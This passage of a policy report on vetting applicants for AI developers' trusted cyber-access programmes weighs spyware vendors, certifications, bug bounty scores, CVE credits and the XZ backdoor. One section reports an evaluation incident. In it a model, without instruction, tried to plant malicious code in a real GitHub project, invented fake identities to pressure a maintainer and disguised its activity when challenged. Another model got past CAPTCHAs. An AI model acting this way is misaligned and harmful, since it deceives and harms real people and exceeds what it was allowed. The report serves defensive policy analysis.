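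A match would be a good reason to ask questions, but the lack of one is weak evidence. Ten resellers and brokers in Mexico had operated since at least 2011 without appearing in the first edition. Some matches will be out of date, because the researchers counted a firm as active in 2024 if they found no sign that it had closed.

### Five tests of legitimacy

A developer could use any of five tests to decide whether a spyware maker or broker is legitimate.

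1. **Is the work lawful?** The answer depends on the country, and courts are slow. It took Koukakis almost five years to get a ruling. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, of offences that included illegal access to computer systems. A US court has also ordered NSO to pay damages for targeting WhatsApp's infrastructure with Pegasus.
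2. **Does it have an export licence?** A licence shows that officials in the seller's country approved the export. They may have done so for diplomatic reasons. Governments can apply export controls to these tools in different ways, which is why the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published Brockmann (2026), *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*. Resellers often operate from countries with looser rules.
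3. **Is it under sanctions?** This is the quickest test to apply. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). American companies need a licence to export listed technology to them, and officials will normally refuse it. Most vendors aren't on any such list.
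4. **Who is the end customer?** At least 19 of the 48 governments that Freedom House, a US democracy group, has identified as repressing exiles abroad use commercial spyware. Refusing vendors that sell to those governments would be a sensible start, but Rijtano describes targets in five European countries.
5. **Can the vendor detect and stop abuse?** A vendor could keep records of its customers' targets, or build in a way to switch a customer off. An outsider has to take the vendor's word for this unless the vendor allows an audit.

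The end-customer test is the most relevant to harm but probably the hardest to apply. A broker who sells to another broker may not know who will use the exploit. In Mexico, resellers of Pegasus appear to have written misleading contracts that hid the product and NSO's part in the sale. An applicant could therefore submit a genuine contract that misrepresents the deal.

### When the tests disagree

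Paragon does well on some tests and badly on others.

| Test | For admitting Paragon | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought Graphite | A US senator has demanded an explanation, and the Italian government used Graphite on human rights defenders |
| Export licence | Its research centre is in Israel, which controls spyware exports | Outsiders can't easily check what a licence allows |
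| Sanctions | It sells to a US agency and is about to join a US stock exchange | Lists often lag years behind the evidence |
| End customer | Government agencies in democracies | Citizen Lab confirmed that two journalists and two activists were targets |
| Safeguards | It cancelled both of its Italian contracts | It has no technical means of detecting misuse or disabling a customer |

CBS News reports on ICE's purchase of Paragon spyware in *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) describes the company's safeguards. Paragon says its Graphite spyware stops working about 12 hours after its last essential update. The company could therefore cut off an abusive customer by withholding updates, but only after someone had noticed the abuse, and the cutoff would not be immediate. Paragon also cancelled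 its Italian contracts instead of investigating, so it did not establish what had happened.

Governments also disagree about the same vendor. The US blacklisted NSO in 2021, but Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus was used in 2026 to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. NSO says it sells only to governments, so at least one government was apparently still using its product.

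US policy is itself inconsistent. In early 2025 the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which was still on the Entity List. Graham and colleagues call this an enforcement gap. The list restricts exports to a company but doesn't by itself stop anyone from investing in it. It is also unclear how far such export rules cover a listed firm that only uses an AI model over the internet. An AI developer that wants to exclude listed firms should therefore write that into its own policy.

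### Lawful interception, exclusion and the Pall Mall Process

Governments that defend the trade say they need it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls commercial intrusion tools an "essential part" of how many countries fight serious crime and threats to national security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. Criminals use encrypted phones, and many police forces can't develop their own tools to get into them. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools. On this view, refusing to deal with vendors that accept rules would send the business to vendors that don't.

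Many critics want to cut vendors off from money and customers. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the digital rights group Access Now wrote to four pension funds about their investment in Paragon's owner. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur, objects that rules for "responsible" spyware make its use seem normal. According to an analysis in Lawfare, nobody has settled how to measure responsible use, and governments may have limited ability to shape the open market without pushing it underground. That risk is also a problem for critics who want to cut vendors off.

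Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to find rules that governments and companies could both accept. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, exploits and hackers for hire, but not tools governments make themselves. The UK government published *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* in April 2025, and 27 countries have signed it.

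On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the US, adopted guidelines for commercial hacking firms. The guidelines ask companies to vet customers, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). They are voluntary and carry no penalties. Access Now had wanted mandatory kill switches and stronger customer checks, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

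A vendor's promise to follow the guidelines would be a poor sixth test for an AI developer to apply for now, because the vendor gives up nothing by making it and no one checks whether it is kept. Israel and India, where many vendors are based, don't take part. In 2025 participants told The Record that the companies taking part, such as NCC Group and Thales, weren't the ones causing concern. Some critics also fear that NSO could use the process to repair its reputation, although diplomats say companies under sanctions won't be consulted.

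A Ukrainian study found little evidence that any signatory to the governments' own code had changed its behaviour, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*. The industry guidelines are more useful as a list of questions. A reviewer can ask how a vendor vets customers, when it last refused one, and what happened the last time somebody reported abuse.

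### What the developers' rules leave open

Anthropic built its programme for defensive security work and says organisations whose main business is something else may not be eligible. It can refuse a spyware maker or an exploit broker on that ground, whoever the customers are. Its extra caution about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers therefore matters most in less obvious cases, such as a company that protects a defence ministry's network.

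Anthropic doesn't define "primarily" or explain what the caution involves. A firm that gets 40% of its revenue from the police can't tell whether the rule applies to it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would judge a company like REDLattice by its own defensive work or by the spyware maker it has merged with.

In mid-2026 OpenAI's published terms for trusted access had no special rule for spyware vendors, exploit brokers or hack-for-hire firms. They limited access to authorised defensive work, which included developing exploits for authorised tests. OpenAI also considered whether an applicant could strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A broker that keeps flaws secret would have trouble meeting that standard, but the standard leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

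Both companies rely heavily on authorisation, which works well for penetration testers but less well for these firms. A spyware maker can buy a phone and authorise its own exploit tests on it, but that authorisation doesn't cover the phones its customers will later break into.

A police officer with a warrant may have legal authority to hack a suspect's phone without having the suspect's permission. OpenAI bans intrusions without "proper authorization", which could mean either legal authority or permission. Anthropic's rule for client work is stricter because it covers only systems that the client owns or operates. A police force doesn't own the suspect's phone.

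A developer can learn more by asking these applicants what they do with flaws they find in other people's products. Most defensive firms can describe how they report flaws to the manufacturer, and can often point to a published fix. A broker or spyware maker would have to lie or admit that it sells or keeps them. Some firms that do classified defensive work won't be able to answer fully, and a developer could offer them a lower tier of access without exploit development.

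## Professional certifications as evidence

A developer may know who an applicant is and what they do with the flaws they find, but still want proof that the applicant can do the work. Security certifications are fairly good evidence of skill, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of good character too.

Anthropic gives three certificates as examples of the offensive qualifications it looks for at Red Team Access. They are the OSCP, from the training company OffSec; the GPEN, from GIAC, a certification body linked to the SANS Institute; and the CREST Registered Tester (CRT), from a British non-profit. Anthropic doesn't name the CISSP, a well-known certificate from the professional association ISC2, but the table includes it.

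Most of the terms come from the issuers' own pages, such as OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020), CREST's *CRT FAQs* and ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026). The GPEN's renewal period comes from O*NET OnLine's *GIAC Certified Penetration Tester (GPEN)*. Three of the prices come from unofficial sources (LabList's *OffSec Certified Professional*, Cyphere and Aims Community College) and may be out of date.

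| | OSCP | GPEN | CRT | CISSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Break into six machines in under 24 hours, then write a report | 82 questions in three hours, some of them hands-on | Practical, two and a half hours | Questions that get harder or easier depending on earlier answers |
| Supervision | Remote, by webcam and shared screen | Remote or at a test centre | Test centre | Test centre |
| Identity check | One government photo ID | Two IDs if remote, one with a photo | Two government IDs, one with a photo | Two IDs |
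| Experience required | None | None | None, but candidates must pass an easier CREST exam first | Five years, or four with a waiver |
| Conduct rules | Academic policy | Code of ethics | Code of conduct | Code of ethics |
| Expiry | Never, though the "OSCP+" label lapses after three years | Four years | Three years | Holders pay an annual fee |
| Price | $1,749 with a course | $999 | £600, or £420 for CREST members | $749, plus the annual fee |
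| How to confirm it | Digital badge | Digital badge | Digitally signed certificate | Digital badge or ISC2's verification service |

Of the OSCP, CRT and GPEN exams, the OSCP is the closest to a real penetration test. Candidates earn points for getting into each machine and more for taking full control of it, and they need 70 out of 100 to pass. They must also write a report detailed enough for another tester to repeat every attack. CREST describes the CRT as an intermediate exam in finding known vulnerabilities with common tools. The GPEN is open-book, and candidates can bring printed notes. None of the three exams requires candidates to discover a zero-day.

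The CISSP is mainly evidence of work experience. Candidates need full-time experience in at least two of eight fields, such as software security or identity management, and an endorsement from somebody in the industry. ISC2 checks the experience only after they pass the exam, according to Destination Certification's *CISSP Exam Requirements*. A manager could earn the certificate without having hacked into a computer. But the CISSP is the only one of the four certifications that requires a work history, which a developer may care about more than exam technique.

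Someone can hold two certificates after passing only one practical exam. In *I passed the CREST CPSA*, Scharf describes how he already had an OSCP, passed CREST's entry-level exam and received the CRT through an equivalence scheme. A reviewer should count the practical skill behind his OSCP and CRT once.

### Accreditations and audits of firms

Firms can hold credentials too. One kind is accreditation, which means an outside body has approved the firm to test or assess other organisations. CREST accredits testing companies and also examines individuals. CHECK is a UK government scheme that approves companies to test public-sector systems and critical infrastructure. A FedRAMP 3PAO is an approved assessor of cloud services that vendors want to sell to the US government.

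An audit examines how a firm protects its own information. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the firm's system for managing security, while a SOC 2 Type II report covers whether its controls worked over a period. A firm that does no security work for others could have either.

Anthropic accepts them at different points in a Red Team application.

| Evidence | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| OSCP, GPEN, CRT or similar | One of three ways for an in-house or government red team to show its ability; compulsory for two testers at a small firm without stronger proof |
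| CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO accreditation | Can be the only proof of this kind that a testing firm needs |
| ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II | One way for an organisation with an in-house red team to show that it has a security programme |

Accreditation is better evidence than an audit or an individual certificate that a firm does authorised testing for others, because someone outside the firm has reviewed it for that purpose. An audit mostly shows whether an organisation can protect its access from theft. The CRT is the minimum qualification for members of a CHECK team, so a firm that submits both its CHECK approval and its testers' CRT certificates is partly giving evidence of the same exam twice.

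### Why a screenshot isn't enough

A screenshot of a certificate is easy to doctor, and it stays the same after the issuer revokes the certificate. OffSec's *Offensive Security Online Exam Proctoring* (2018) reported that a growing number of people were claiming certificates they had never earned or had lost. OffSec partly blamed its own procedure, which was slow because OffSec would not confirm a certificate without the holder's permission. It introduced digital badges to help, and its *Academic Policy* now allows it to disclose a person's status to anyone who asks.

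Anthropic's preference for issuers' directories deals with both problems if the issuer keeps its records current. Anthropic makes an exception for some items, such as an audit certificate listed on the firm's own website, which is weaker evidence because the firm controls the page.

A genuine certification badge shows that someone with that name passed the exam. Anthropic asks for the applicant's identity details, but the applicant may not be one of the two testers a small firm has to name. A reviewer should therefore contact the testers separately and ask whether they work for the firm.

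### Leaked exams and hired candidates

The best-documented case of exam misconduct involves CREST. In August 2020, someone posted hundreds of files bearing the branding of NCC Group, a large British security firm, on GitHub and Dropbox. Some contained notes on two of CREST's exams. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

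CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence and identified 25 files of concern out of about 400. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that CREST concluded NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its rules twice between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed exams, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST imposed new requirements on NCC Group but did not expel it.

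NCC Group (2021) stressed that the investigation found no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage, or that the company had approved of the activity. The first finding is weak because the investigator was looking for cheating that was at least six years old and relied partly on people coming forward. CREST kept the full report confidential, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), so outsiders can't judge the evidence. Nobody has established who posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*.

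CREST also had an awkward relationship with NCC Group, the company it was judging. The chair of CREST's British branch was a director at NCC Group, though he took no part in the investigation. The panel that considered the investigator's report came from CREST's elected executive, so its members were NCC Group's competitors and peers.

There is much less evidence on stand-in candidates. OffSec began supervising OSCP exams in 2018, after cheating attempts increased and certain groups persisted. Around that time, forum user JoJoCal19 repeated a claim that an "OSCP farm" in India took the exam for paying customers. The same user had heard of a manager who interviewed about 100 OSCP holders who couldn't explain how to conduct a penetration test. Both claims are hearsay, and the figure of 100 sounds exaggerated.

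OffSec didn't supervise the exam in its early years, which still matters because those certificates remain valid. OffSec's *Everything you need to know about the OSCP+* explains that only the "+" expires, and according to its page, Anthropic asks for an OSCP without specifying the newer version. A reviewer can check the date of issue. In 2018, OffSec suggested that employers test candidates' skills themselves, and an AI developer could do that in a short technical interview.

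It's unclear how common cheating is. OffSec described cheating attempts as "few and far between" in the same article that reported the increase. GIAC (2025) lists impersonation and stolen exam questions among the things it prohibits, but gives no figures for either. A count of the people caught would also leave out anyone who cheated undetected.

### What AI does to the exams

An exam is weaker evidence of a person's skill if a chatbot can take it for them. OffSec bans chatbots from all its exams except the OSEE, which lasts almost three days, because it regards using one as similar to getting help from another person. Candidates may still use Google, including the AI summaries in its search results. TCM Security, a competing issuer, lets candidates use AI if they disclose how they used it, according to its *AI Tools and Certification Exams*.

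Chatbots could probably help an OSCP candidate a great deal. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude did most of the hands-on work against real organisations, and models have improved since. The best ones could very likely break into the six machines that OffSec makes vulnerable for the exam. This is an inference from other hacking work, and a supervised attempt at the exam would be better evidence. In the meantime, a reviewer should give very little weight to practice labs that applicants complete at home, since the reviewer can't tell who or what did the work.

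How closely an issuer watches its candidates therefore matters more than how hard the exam is. When OffSec introduced supervision, candidates could switch off the webcam during breaks and have a phone or another person in the room. OffSec now requires them to scan the room, keep phones away from the desk and leave the camera on during breaks. For remote GPEN exams, GIAC requires a locked-down browser, and candidates must hold up a mirror or phone camera to show that they have no hidden screens. GIAC said in January 2025 that it also uses data forensics and AI-enabled detection to spot suspicious results.

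Other issuers have changed their procedures more recently:

- ISC2 moved three more of its exams to adaptive testing in 2025, according to ISC2's *2025 Annual Report*. The CISSP has used it since 2017. Leaked questions are less useful when candidates don't all see the same ones.
- Since May 2026, Red Hat, a software company that certifies IT staff, has checked candidates' government IDs before exam day, according to Red Hat's *Elevating your exam experience*.
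- Outside computer security, the accountancy body ACCA decided to scrap most remote exams, according to AI CERTs' *Exam cheating prevention drives ACCA to scrap most remote exams*.

Candidates can take the CRT only at test centres, on a machine with no internet access. That makes it the hardest of Anthropic's three examples to pass with a chatbot's help, even though the OSCP is a longer and more realistic exam.

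### Skill and character

All four issuers have rules on conduct. OffSec forbids people to use what they learn to break the law, act unethically or harm anyone. GIAC bars holders from taking part in unlawful acts that harm the community and from misusing privileges they receive at work. ISC2 requires members to act legally and to report other members who break its code. CREST candidates sign a code of conduct when they book the exam.

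A promise to follow these rules is only as good as its enforcement, which depends heavily on somebody noticing misconduct and complaining to the issuer. ISC2's ethics committee also prefers the "most limited and conservative action consistent with its findings". That is fair to members, but it makes the lack of a sanction weaker evidence of good conduct.

The issuers publish little about how often they revoke certificates for bad conduct. ISC2 had 270,764 members and associates at the end of 2025, but its account of the year doesn't include how many it disciplined. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean good behaviour or few complaints. To find out whether certificates predict good conduct, researchers would need to compare misconduct rates for certified testers and equally skilled testers without certificates, which the issuers don't appear to publish.

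A criminal record doesn't necessarily prevent someone from getting certified. ISC2 asks candidates about felony convictions and pending charges, involvement in computer crime, and professional licences they have lost. A candidate who answers yes may be ineligible but can ask ISC2 for clearance. Misdemeanours and sealed convictions don't count. ISC2's guidance doesn't describe a check of criminal records, so the questions may do little to stop a candidate who lies. OffSec sets no prerequisites for the OSCP and awards it to anyone who passes the exam.

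The cost of the exams doesn't deter capable attackers either. The GPEN costs $999 per person, according to GIAC's price list. Somebody who already breaks into companies for a living might need less preparation than an honest beginner. Passing the exam is evidence of skill, but it is no harder for a dishonest candidate than for an honest one.

### A name the issuer has checked

A certificate can still make a false identity harder to use. Someone using a stolen name would have to pass the issuer's identity check as well as the developer's, and then take a supervised exam or find a skilled accomplice to take it. For the CRT, whoever takes the exam would have to bring two government IDs to a test centre.

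Remote exams offer less protection against impostors than in-person exams. OffSec's supervisor looks at an ID through a webcam, and GIAC accepts a library card as the second ID for a remote GPEN exam. A forged passport that fools the certificate issuer may also fool the AI developer. An older certificate is generally better evidence than one from last month, because an impostor would have had to start preparing years ago. Certificates from the years when OffSec did not supervise its exams are an exception.

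Issuers can also revoke certificates, so a developer that catches a certified tester misusing a model can complain to the issuer. GIAC accepts complaints from any member of the public, and its sanctions include revoking certificates and reporting the violation to other certifying organisations. OffSec revokes certificates for unethical conduct and bans the holder for life, according to its *Can my certification and/or badge ever be revoked*. A tester who applied under their real name could then lose future work, whereas an attacker using a stolen name would mainly lose the exam fee and the cost of the identity.

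Revoking a certificate protects other developers only if they hear about it. A developer that relied on a certificate should keep the link to the issuer's page and recheck the page periodically.

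## Track records: bug bounties, CVE credits and public code

A track record should be better evidence of someone's ability than a certificate, because it covers months or years of work rather than one exam day, and the work was often done for strangers with no reason to flatter them. But how reliable the record is depends heavily on who writes it.

Anthropic accepts several kinds:

- A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer a recent CVE credit, or a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority (an organisation that may add entries to the catalogue). Either must be in the firm's own name.
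- An in-house or government red team can use public research or conference talks to show its ability.
- Applicants can link to bug bounty profiles, as long as the profiles are publicly visible.

Anthropic gives no minimum bounty score and doesn't say how serious the credited flaw must be. Individuals are limited to Defense Access, however good their record is.

### How HackerOne keeps score

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations and gives each researcher three scores.

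HackerOne's *Reputation* describes a researcher's reputation as a running total that starts at 100. A researcher gains 7 points when an organisation accepts a report, loses 5 when it finds a report not applicable and loses 10 for spam. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment.

HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines the other two. Signal is the average number of points per report, excluding bounties, and runs from −10 to 7. It also excludes duplicates and reports the organisation marks as informative. Impact is the average number of points per bounty, up to 50. The table works out the scores of two invented researchers.

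| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted reports | 6 (+42) | 11 (+77) |
| Not applicable | 2 (−10) | 6 (−30) |
| Informative | 2 (0) | None |
| Bounties | 1 above average (+25), 2 slightly below (+30), 1 far below (+10) | 5 far below average (+50) |
| Reputation | 100 + 42 − 10 + 65 = 197 | 100 + 77 − 30 + 50 = 197 |
| Signal | 32 / 8 = 4.0 | 47 / 17 = 2.8 |
| Impact | 65 / 4 = 16.3 | 50 / 5 = 10.0 |

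Ana and Ben have the same reputation, but Ana's reports are more reliable and tend to concern more serious flaws.

The organisation that receives a report decides whether it is valid and what it is worth, and HackerOne sets the formula for turning those decisions into scores. johnk's *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements* says that HackerOne has changed the formula without recalculating old scores, so equal scores from different years may not mean the same thing. A $500 bounty from a small programme can earn more points than a $20,000 bounty from a high-paying one, and everyone who collaborates on an accepted report gets the full 7 points. A reviewer should therefore look at which organisations paid the applicant, and for what, before looking at the scores.

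### Who writes a CVE entry

Many numbering authorities are software makers that issue CVE entries for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority best placed to judge a flaw, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body steps in. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway. MITRE, the programme's non-profit secretariat, also accepts requests directly from finders when the maker is unwilling or can't be reached.

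The authority also decides whether to credit anyone, because the rules make credit optional. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, found no credits in 570 records, although GitHub displays them on its own web pages. Linux developer Greg KH (2026) replied that most authorities leave the field empty, partly because of "squabbling" over who deserves credit. The US National Vulnerability Database has no field for credits.

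An honest researcher can find a serious flaw and have no credit in the official record. Before rejecting a researcher's claim to have found a flaw, a reviewer should check the software maker's security advisory. Credits can also overstate a firm's record, since a firm that is a numbering authority can write the credit lines for flaws in its own products. A reviewer should count the firm's listing as an authority and any credit it gave itself together as one piece of evidence.

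Becoming a listed CVE numbering authority takes more work than getting a CVE credit. The organisation needs approval for the range of products it covers, must publish a disclosure policy and can lose its status for breaking the rules. Individuals can't be numbering authorities. This restriction comes up in a mailing-list exchange with Fernandez (2025), in *Becoming a CVE Naming Authority for your project*. Fernandez also says that small projects often find it easier to dispute a false CVE than to register as an authority.

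Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, describes a dispute over a CVE in *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts on his blog. A researcher reported that curl could wrongly trust a website whose address began with a dot. The project fixed the bug but refused to issue a CVE, because such addresses don't work on the ordinary internet and an attacker would need access to the victim's machine. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which first contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons twice more and ruled in curl's favour in June.

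Some doubtful flaws get CVE entries. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allows an entry with a "disputed" tag when the evidence doesn't prove that the flaw exists, so a reviewer should look for that tag.

### What a commit history proves

Most public code is in Git, a tool that stores each change as a "commit". Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and from the commit before it, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing every later identifier. This protects the sequence of changes but doesn't prove who wrote them, because whoever makes a commit supplies the author's name, email address and date, and Git doesn't check them. A cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the commit, but anyone can create a key.

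Records that other people keep are better evidence. A reviewer can check when the hosting site received the code, who reviewed it, and whether established maintainers accepted it.

The number of stars on a GitHub project is much worse evidence. Users award stars to projects they like, and merchants sell them in batches. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

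- An account stars one project and does almost nothing else.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more projects, with at least half the group reaching each project within 30 days.

One study found six million suspected fake stars on GitHub. After excluding projects that probably had not sought them, it identified 18,617 that appeared to have run fake-star campaigns. In July 2024, the worst month, about 17% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars were in this group.

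The researchers couldn't prove that any particular star was fake. However, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This suggests the method works fairly well. Most of the deleted projects probably spread malware, but developers also buy stars to improve their résumés.

The accounts behind the stars rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or joined discussions, activities that He and colleagues describe as considerably harder to fake. That was a reasonable conclusion from data ending in 2024, but AI agents can now do all three.

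### AI-written reports and the value of a credit

In January 2026 curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports because of low-quality AI-generated submissions, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. It briefly moved its reporting to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). After receiving more than 30 reports in a month, Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, began requiring a Signal score of at least 1.0 from all reporters except newcomers.

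Invalid reports were common long before chatbots. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, put the average share of valid reports at 19% on its own platform and under 5% at Facebook.

The AI-assisted reports soon improved. By April about 15% of curl's reports were genuine vulnerabilities again, although nearly all showed signs of AI help. According to Willison (2026), curl was receiving reports in May at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg considered their quality "way higher than ever before". Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 that 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours that month, as many as curl had received in two months in 2024. The exhausted maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can share the work.

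Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from submitting junk for money, but reports kept arriving in large numbers, and many of the new findings are trivial. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 findings from an AI scanner. The project confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg would like to dismiss the least serious vulnerabilities, but expects that somebody else would then issue the CVEs. He has estimated that curl may publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, compared with 188 in its history up to May.

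Across the industry, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

A new credit is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which she had found with the company's scanner. A credit that names only a person wouldn't show how much of the work a model did. The CVE rules allow credits for tools but don't require them.

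A credit usually shows that someone reported the flaw to people who could fix it, which may matter more for vetting than skill does. But this evidence of good intentions is easy to fake, because an attacker who finds fifty flaws with a model can report two minor ones and keep the rest.

Anthropic's preference for a recent credit makes sense as a check that a firm is still active. But recent credits are the easiest to earn, so asking for an older one as well would make a qualifying record much harder to fake.

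### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

Even a long record of useful work can be part of an attack. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Somebody using the name Jia Tan sends the project a small, harmless improvement. |
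| April to June 2022 | Two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complain about slow progress. Kumar calls for a new maintainer. Collin mentions long-term mental health problems and points out that the project is an unpaid hobby. Ens suggests handing it over. |
| Late June 2022 | Collin describes Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already. |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan is adding code without needing Collin's approval. |
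| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time and arranges to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. |
| June 2023 | An account called Hans Jansen contributes code that the backdoor will later use. |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and releases version 5.6.0. |
| March 2024 | Jia Tan releases an updated version, and Jansen asks Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt it. |
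| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposes the backdoor. |

The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers through SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely. Jia Tan hid the main code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, so even a reviewer who read the commit history carefully would have missed it.

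Freund found the backdoor by accident. While testing other software, he noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers use.

In January 2024, Jia Tan would have looked like an excellent applicant for a trusted access programme, with a record of more than two years and hundreds of useful commits to software that much of the internet depends on. Checking that the work was genuine would only have made the application look stronger.

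Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or proved that the same people controlled the other accounts. Shared control seems likely because those accounts had almost no history elsewhere and all advanced the same plan. An identity check would at least have forced the operators to produce a person to go with the name. A state agency could have done that, but it would have exposed that person to later investigation.

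### A model that made its own supporters

In July 2026 an AI model tried something similar without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

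In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

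In another run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated users, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

These were rare events under permissive conditions, and AISI can't be sure how far the agents understood that the targets were real. The attempt was also far cruder than the XZ operation and lasted days instead of years. But it showed that a model can invent supporters and argue through them with little human labour. An operator still can't build a two-year record any faster, but could now maintain many false identities at once.

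### Sybil attacks and cheap pseudonyms

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several. John Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which considers a system whose members know each other only through messages. Such a system could require every identity to solve a difficult puzzle at the same time, but someone with ten times the minimum computing power could still run ten identities. If the system tests identities at different times, the same computer can pass for any number of them.

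Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many people. If two members can admit someone, an attacker who controls two can admit any number of false identities. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

An AI developer that checks passports acts as a central authority for its own applicants' identities, but it doesn't certify the GitHub accounts that praised an applicant's code. Five such accounts might belong to five experts or to one person using a language model, so whoever vets the applicant should count only the accounts they can confirm are independent.

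Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied a related problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can easily change their names, they can misbehave, abandon their reputation and return as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick modeled this as a repeated game in which strangers meet and either cooperate or cheat. They showed that communities can sustain cooperation by distrusting newcomers until they prove themselves, and that no other arrangement does substantially better while names are easy to change. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they are distrusted at first too.

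On HackerOne, a bad record is worse than none, which gives its owner a reason to open another account. A new account starts with 100 points and falls to zero after 20 inapplicable reports. Node.js turns away researchers with a poor Signal score but lets new ones submit a limited number of reports.

A developer can reduce this incentive by tying access to a verified person and keeping a record of refusals. It should also be wary of applicants whose public history began shortly before they applied, even though some will be honest beginners.

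### Weighing a record

Three properties make a record harder to fake:

- **Age.** Old work is harder to fake, as with certificates, and work from before capable AI models also says more about the person's own skill. The reviewer should take the date from a source the applicant doesn't control.
- **Difficulty.** A serious flaw in widely used, heavily tested software is better evidence than a dozen minor ones in obscure programs. The applicant should be able to explain the finding in a short call.
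- **Independent confirmation.** The software maker's security team can say whether it dealt with the applicant, and an established maintainer can say whether the work was useful. The reviewer should find their contact details independently. This is harder when a researcher has no legal name on record, as with many of curl's reporters.

The table uses invented percentages to compare how often honest and hostile applicants would have three kinds of record. A higher ratio means stronger evidence.

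| Record | Honest applicants who have it | Hostile applicants who have it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CVE credit from the past six months for a minor flaw | 60% | 30% | 2 |
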